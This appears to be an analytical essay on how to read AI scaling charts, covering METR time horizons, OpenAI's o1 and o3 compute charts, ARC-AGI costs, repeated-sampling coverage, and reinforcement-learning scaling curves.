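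The number of doublings per year has almost doubled, from 1.7 to 3.3. A constant return to effective compute cannot easily explain this. To double the yearly gain with G unchanged, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold, because doubling a logarithm means squaring the number. With physical compute still growing fourfold, methods would have to become 36 times as efficient every year. It seems more likely that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning changed G, at least for the kinds of task that METR uses, though the chart cannot distinguish between these explanations.

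Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, which tests models without tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Ord argues that scores on all recent benchmarks have become less representative of everything else a model does, because developers can apply the new training mainly where they can check the answers.

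METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

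### A jump or a steeper slope

Whether a chart shows progress accelerating can depend on which models it includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on a study of Anthropic's internal data that METR published in November 2026. The study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A chart of the public models alone could also be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. When unreleased models were added, the steeper slope described the data better.

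The two readings lead to very different forecasts, because after a single jump progress returns to its old rate from a higher starting point, while a steeper slope keeps widening the lead. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own help with research, which means a higher e in the formula above. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this as a reason to forecast that AI will surpass human AI researchers in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

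### Horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from inside two companies to argue that charts of this kind badly overstate what AI can do at work. For the same models, the trend implied horizons at 80 percent success that were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The trend also implied that the best model on 1 September 2026 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

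Naam took the long horizons in this comparison from estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. The estimate of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success in September is about the same as the 27 hours that METR reported at 50 percent success in November. If the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent one, as it was for GPT-5, METR's result would imply an 80 percent horizon of roughly 5 hours. That is still about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the model-matched ratio of 33 is plausible, but much of the ratio of 133 comes from the conversion.

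OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents affect its own research. One of the report's results, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents complete 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is compatible with the 12-minute figure, though it sounds much better. A curve of METR's type through both points has a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. The curve falls more gradually than GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, so the gap between the OpenAI and METR horizons looks about twice as large at 80 percent success as at 50 percent. These ratios are rough, since they compare different models as well as different tasks.

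Tasks that nobody could finish would have the same effect, an objection that Naam's addendum discusses. Suppose 15 percent of the tasks that employees delegate are impossible, perhaps because the request is unclear or the idea does not work. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones. On a curve about as steep as GPT-5's, that divides the 80 percent horizon by nearly six but shortens the 50 percent horizon by only about a third. If more than 20 percent of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80 percent horizon. METR's tasks, which come with full instructions and an automatic scorer, probably include far fewer impossible tasks.

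The estimates of how long a job takes a person may also differ. An employee who knows the code can finish a job faster than an outside engineer, so the company's estimate for the same job would be shorter than METR's.

Naam also answers the objections that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. None of the objections removes the gap entirely. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI found its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index.

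A constant gap would lower the line without changing the doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But at METR's rate, the horizon would only slightly more than double in four months, and a change in the mix of delegated tasks could easily hide an increase of that size. The evidence that real-work horizons are shorter is much stronger than the evidence that they are growing more slowly.

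Horizons also don't measure how much time AI saves. OpenAI's September report in the same series announced an automated "research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days, but OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on a single task.

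### Compute and revenue

In the same discussion as Ord's S-curves, West brought up two OpenAI charts that extend the argument from ability to revenue. One shows the company's compute roughly tripling each year, and the other shows its revenue doing the same. In the accompanying text, OpenAI describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. A reader could easily conclude that tripling compute triples revenue.

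Any two quantities that grow exponentially form a power law when plotted against each other. If compute grows by a factor c each year and another quantity by a factor r, then

quantity ∝ compute^(log r / log c)

OpenAI's revenue and compute both tripled each year (r = c = 3), so the exponent is 1. A quantity that doubled each year for unrelated reasons would also fit a power law in compute perfectly, with an exponent of 0.63. Two years of growth give only three points per chart, and the fit doesn't show what would happen if compute grew at a different rate.

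Ord found an exponent so close to 1 suspicious. Loss falls with compute at an exponent of only about 0.05 in the 2020 law, and the effect of lower loss on revenue depends on many things, including how useful people find a better model, how hard rivals compete, and whether the company is running out of new customers. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all these effects combined to give exactly proportional returns, and kept doing so while the company shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning and reasoning.

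Revenue may instead determine how much compute OpenAI can afford. Ord also suggested that OpenAI may set its prices so that revenue keeps pace with the investment it has received. He was unsure what the compute figure included. If much of that compute serves customers, part of the match between compute and revenue is nearly automatic, because more paying users need more chips. Ord did not believe that revenue would have risen tenfold if OpenAI had increased its compute tenfold in one of those years.

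## Test-time compute charts for reasoning models

Reasoning models made it common to plot test-time compute on the horizontal axis. This compute has to be paid for again with every question. Charts often don't show whether it went into one long chain of reasoning or a thousand separate attempts.

### OpenAI's o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with a two-panel chart. Both panels show pass@1 accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Pass@1 is the share of questions the model gets right with a single answer to each. The vertical axes are linear, while the horizontal axes show compute on a logarithmic scale without numbers. The left panel shows compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the right panel compute spent on answering.

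Readers can still measure ratios from the tick marks. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated that each panel covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy in the right panel rises from roughly 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points for every tenfold increase in answering compute. In the left panel, it rises from 33 to 66 percent, or about 16 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Neither line can continue for long. At its current slope, the right-hand line would reach 100 percent with less than five times more compute.

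Because the axes have no numbers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the last point in the right panel cost ten cents a question or a hundred dollars. Readers can also easily mistake the left panel's compute axis for total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* discusses a similar chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, and concludes that the axis most likely covers reinforcement learning alone. The earliest version of o1 on that chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25 percent, which would be unlikely for a model with so little total training. If reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining by the end, the hundredfold increase in the left panel added only about 1 percent to total training compute.

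The panels may not be independent either. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning, so if OpenAI didn't limit how long each version reasoned, some of the rise in the left panel came from longer reasoning.

### The o3 chart

In December 2024 OpenAI had a preview of o3 tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that most people find easy. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports scores of 75.7 and 87.5 percent at two levels of compute. The best o1 result on the chart was 32 percent, and many people concluded that AI had gone from 32 to 88 percent in a few months.

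The table shows the two o3 runs on the benchmark's 100 semi-private tasks. The token counts per attempt follow from ARC Prize's totals.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per attempt | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per task, first estimate | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| Cost per task, March 2025 | about $200 | about $30,000 |
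| Cost per task, December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

The attempts were equally long in both runs, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer thinking. A 171-fold increase in attempts only roughly halved the share of unsolved tasks, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, points out that the chart doesn't show o1 and o3 at the same cost anywhere. The lower-compute o3 run used more than 10 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the higher-compute run used more than 1,000 times as much. The logarithmic axis makes these differences look modest. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the benchmark's public training set, which it had not done with o1. The o3 scores therefore partly reflect extra compute and training on benchmark data, and readers can't use the chart to separate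 these effects from real improvement in the model.

The dollar figures were guesses, because o3 was not yet on sale. Willison recorded the first estimate for the 400 public tasks as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model, and the estimates rose tenfold. (Ord inferred the $30,000 in the table, since ARC Prize had dropped that run from the chart.) In a thread on the revised chart, Ord (2025) observed that o3 now sat barely above the o1 trend, and that training on the benchmark could explain the difference. ARC Prize later adopted the $80 price of o3-pro, which put the cheaper run back near its original position. The model's token use and score stayed the same through both price changes. The objection about training on the benchmark still holds, but the one about cost is now much weaker.

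OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview on the chart and used less test-time compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium.

### Ord's tests and his forecast

Ord's essay for Forethought describes what would count as real progress on a chart of this kind. A developer should test the old and new models at overlapping costs so that readers can compare them directly. The new model's curve should then be steeper or level off at a higher score. If one method levels off at 40 percent and another at 80, more compute will not close the gap. Ord would also like to see a curve for brute force (the same model trying repeatedly) and one for people. On a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks, people's scores rise more steeply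 with time than the models' scores do.

As with training, Ord is less impressed by a constant-factor gain, which only moves the curve left. But a large enough constant can matter more than the slope, as it has on this benchmark.

In January 2025 Ord estimated how long it would take for o3's 88 percent score to become affordable. The high-compute run cost about $3,000 a task, and a person would do the same task for about $3. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year and hardware was getting 1.4 times cheaper each year, so costs should fall about fourfold a year. A thousandfold fall would take about five years. Ord's best guess was less than six years, but he was confident that it would be a matter of years. ARC Prize, which put the human cost at $5 a task, had advised readers to plan for a "fairly short timeline".

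In the next table, the November figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, and the last row comes from Latent Space (2026), a newsletter that relayed ARC Prize's results.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
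| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

Thirteen months after Ord's essay, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat o3's score for a fraction of what a human would cost. That was within his outer limit of six years, but much sooner than his central estimate. The cost of scoring at least 88 percent fell by a factor of almost 9,000 in 14 months.

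That factor exaggerates the general trend, because the 1,024-attempt run was on the flat part of o3's curve, where a few more points were very expensive. A slightly better model could reach the same score without getting near the flat part. At 75 percent, where o3 needed only six attempts, the cost fell about 53-fold in 11 months. This is still much faster than fourfold a year, though by then developers had also had more time to train on puzzles of this type.

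Other evidence is closer to Ord's assumption. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27 percent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Ord was right that the chart compared models at very different costs, but a chart of two models at one moment can't show how fast costs will fall, so he had to take that rate from elsewhere.

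### Why repeated attempts give smooth curves

The o3 preview's attempts are an example of repeated sampling, in which a model tries the same problem many times from scratch. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to two problems, one the model solves half the time and one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

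| Attempts, k | Easier problem, p = 0.5 | Harder problem, p = 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average is the coverage of this two-problem test. On a log-x chart, it climbs by 29 points, then 27, then 18, much like the o1 chart. Neither problem shows this pattern on its own. The model solves the easier one within about ten attempts, and the harder one starts to add to the average only after that.

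Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured such curves with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27 percent of a set of mathematics problems on a single attempt and 57 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software faults, coverage for a DeepSeek model rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. Most of the curves followed

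coverage ≈ exp(a · k^b)

with a and b both negative, though a few fitted poorly. Once coverage is high, this means that the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of k.

That is odd, because on any single problem the chance of failure shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential pattern on 128 mathematics problems and traced the power law to the mixture. Suppose that among the hardest problems, those with p near zero, the density of problems with success rate p is C · p^(b−1), where b is now a positive number. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average failure rate after many attempts is

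∫ e^(−kp) · C · p^(b−1) dp ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. The failures on each problem die out exponentially, but there is always a supply of still harder problems whose failures have barely begun to. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9 percent of the problems unsolved and 100 leave 1 percent. With more very hard problems, b is smaller. At b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. The two-problem test has no such supply, so its curve eventually becomes exponential.

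So the exponent depends on both the model and the problem set. Deleting the hardest tenth of a benchmark would change the shape of the curve even if the model stayed the same. The model may also be able to solve problems it has not solved yet. If its success rate on a single attempt is 0.001, it will fail all of its first 100 attempts about 90 percent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore forecast the exponent by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, which allows for problems with no successes so far. On artificial data with a known exponent, their relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the coverage curve.

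The choice of horizontal axis matters here too. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is stronger per attempt than the 8-billion version, but each attempt takes far more compute. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against total compute, the small model did better on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of competitive programming problems called CodeContests, the large model almost always had higher coverage for the same compute.

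Ord noticed that these brute-force curves look nearly straight between 20 and 80 percent, as o1's does. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the published chart gave little evidence either way, because repetition alone also produces a steady climb on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis.

### Coverage and the answer a user receives

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user who receives 10,000 answers still has to find the right one. For computer code with good tests, or a proof in a formal language, a program can find it by checking each answer. An ordinary mathematics question has no such check, and the gap between coverage and the share of problems for which the right answer is selected can be very large. The table shows results from Brown and colleagues for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a set of mathematics problems.

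| Attempts | Coverage | Score with the best selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

The team tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. Performance levelled off at around 100 attempts with all three. A reader who mistook the coverage curve for the model's score would think the model performs more than twice as well as it does.

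Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a single attempt is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote among thousands will almost always pick the wrong answer. As the number of votes grows, accuracy on each problem moves toward 0 or 100 percent, depending on whether the most common answer is right. In OpenAI's results, a vote among 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74 to 83 percent. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, the score went from 69.2 to 68.4 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

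Better selection methods can raise scores further. OpenAI raised the AIME score to 93 percent by ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. It also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system scored 213 points when it chose which programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 by submitting at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The 362 is close to coverage because the contest's grader picked out the good programs, and the rules don't allow contestants that many submissions.

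Even automatic checkers become less trustworthy as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts produces a correct program, and one in 100 produces a wrong program that passes the tests. The first program to pass will then be wrong 91 percent of the time. Real tests can both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Brown's team found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. Tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

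### Gains from training and gains from longer answers

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor in that it has had reinforcement learning and writes much longer answers. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the effects of these changes using Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. He plotted the model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line. He then marked the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the base model for Sonnet 3.7. The vertical distance from that point up to the line is the gain from training at equal answer length. The further rise along the line to the longest answers is the gain from thinking longer.

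| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's, and that share of the improvement therefore takes about 30 times as much inference compute on every question.

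The estimates come from one pair of models from one company. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base than Ord assumed, part of the gain in the first column came from that base, and the share from longer answers would be even higher. A straight trend line cannot hold for scores near 0 or 100 percent, which affects the AIME figure most, though Ord found that an S-curve led to the same conclusion. An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI divided the gains about equally between training and longer answers. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking, but its visible answers were still about twice as long as the base model's. They therefore credited training with some of the benefit of length.

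A harder problem is that the training and the longer answers work together. A full comparison would need four results: the base model with short and long answers, and the trained model with short and long answers. Ord has no result for the base model with answers 30 times as long. If those longer answers would not have improved its score, then on MATH Level 5 the 28 points appear only when a model has both the training and the tokens, and it is equally fair to credit all 34 points to training. The 82 percent is therefore a good guide to how much of the gain must be paid for in extra tokens on every use, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen if a developer skipped the training and let an older model write more.

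### The exchange rate between training and thinking

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more test-time compute. On the o1 chart, the line for training is about half as steep as the line for test-time compute, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of training compute. Matching the gain from 10 times the test-time compute therefore takes 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. Raising the score from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the test-time compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

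A second chart, from the launch of o3, gives some support. It shows that increasing reinforcement learning compute by four orders of magnitude raised the score on a version of AIME from about 26 to 88 percent. The result also holds if we convert the scores to log-odds, which allows for the flattening of an S-curve at both ends. The first chart then implies that going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 11,000 times as much compute, and the second implies about 4,500 times as much.

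Ord also compares successive models. OpenAI gave o3 about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3, as the exchange rate predicts. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weak support for the exchange rate because Ord inferred GPT-5's training compute from the same pattern. Successive models also differ in other ways, and any improvement from those differences makes reinforcement learning look more valuable than it was.

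Extra compute can be worth buying even when the slope on the chart is shallow. When reinforcement learning cost 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Getting the same gain from longer answers would have tripled the cost of serving every user. This advantage disappears when the two stages of training cost the same, because another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought leading companies were close to this point.

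Ord then extended the argument to pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the typical step between numbered GPT models, is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. By his conversion, matching that step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it combines two rough conversions whose errors multiply.

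Epoch AI agrees that more thinking is often the more efficient choice on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before, and an exchange rate cannot express that. Epoch's main objection is that the evidence is thin, since it consists of slopes read from a few dots on axes without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so later methods have probably improved on o1's slope. Doubling that slope would erase the difference between Ord's two panels, and in one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at much smaller scale.

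### S-shaped training curves

That comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. The team trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B = 1, the model has made 9 percent of the gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50 percent at C_mid, 91 percent at ten times C_mid and 99 percent at a hundred times. The middle of this curve looks straight on a log-x chart. A reader who extends that straight section by another factor of ten in compute would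 expect a large gain, but the formula gives a small one.

The ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, while a more efficient way of running the training mainly got the model to a similar ceiling sooner. A method that leads early can therefore fall behind later. Two invented recipes that both start at 0.20 with B = 1 can illustrate this.

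| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.52, midpoint at 1,000 hours | Ceiling 0.61, midpoint at 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A team that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues argue that a team can detect this by fitting the curve to the early part of a run. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and its prediction closely matched the result at 100,000 GPU-hours.

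Each of these ceilings applies to one model trained repeatedly on the same set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. A pretraining law, by contrast, describes what happens as the model and the data grow. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the larger mixture-of-experts model in the study matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

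The data often cannot show whether a curve is approaching a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and both had an average R² above 0.99. The plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most teams can afford. Extrapolations to about twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

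Khatri's team also extrapolated to twice the compute in its largest test. Ord's factor of 10,000 has some direct support, because OpenAI's second chart covers that range. The factor of a million has no comparable support. The S-curve suggests that this factor could be too low for a fixed model and problem set, which might never make the gain. Khatri's comparison of methods suggests that it could be too high for a developer with a better recipe.

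### When more thinking goes with lower accuracy

A model can think longer and do worse, even though the charts above all rise to the right. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at high reasoning effort, wrong answers tended to use more tokens than right ones, and answers that arrived early were more often correct.

A correlation between longer thinking and wrong answers doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the errors. Hard puzzles take longer and are easier to get wrong, so the same pattern would appear even if every additional token helped. To measure the effect of thinking, a tester has to vary the amount of it on the same puzzles. When ARC Prize compared medium and high effort on puzzles that o3 solved at both settings, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers. On easy puzzles, high effort often cost more without improving accuracy.

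High effort did do harm in another way, because o3 often returned no answer. The table shows how much the result depends on how missing answers are treated.

| Model at high effort | Tasks answered, out of 100 | Correct among those answered | Correct if missing answers count as wrong | Same model at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37 | 82% | 30% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 29 | 89% | 26% | 42% |

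Plotting the third column would show a large benefit from more thinking, while plotting the fourth would show a large loss. ARC Prize rejected both figures and left the high-effort runs off its leaderboard. The third column is inflated because the tasks that returned an answer were the easier ones. The fourth counts timeouts as reasoning failures, although either one leaves the user without a correct answer.

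### How reports from 2026 show cost

The most useful change since the o1 chart is that testers now often report cost alongside the score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the horizontal axis shows cost per task, and a line joins one model's results at different levels of reasoning effort. Readers can see the slope and plateau Ord asked for, and compare models where their costs overlap. ARC Prize notes that the lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so a line may also stop because of that limit.

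Other reports give a single total for each model. According to Latent Space, the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculated in February 2026 that running all its benchmarks cost $892 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $547 on GLM-5, the leading model with downloadable weights. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain in intelligence over Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17 percent lower cost per task. One point per model is enough to show that the newer model is the better buy at that setting, but not which model would score higher if both had ten times the budget.

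The cost of a test run also depends on more than how much the model reasons. One other factor is the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness, and 99.9 percent at a cost of $19,000 with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps. The results differ because the second harness let the model reuse more of its own work, but a line drawn through the two points would suggest that spending more makes the model worse.
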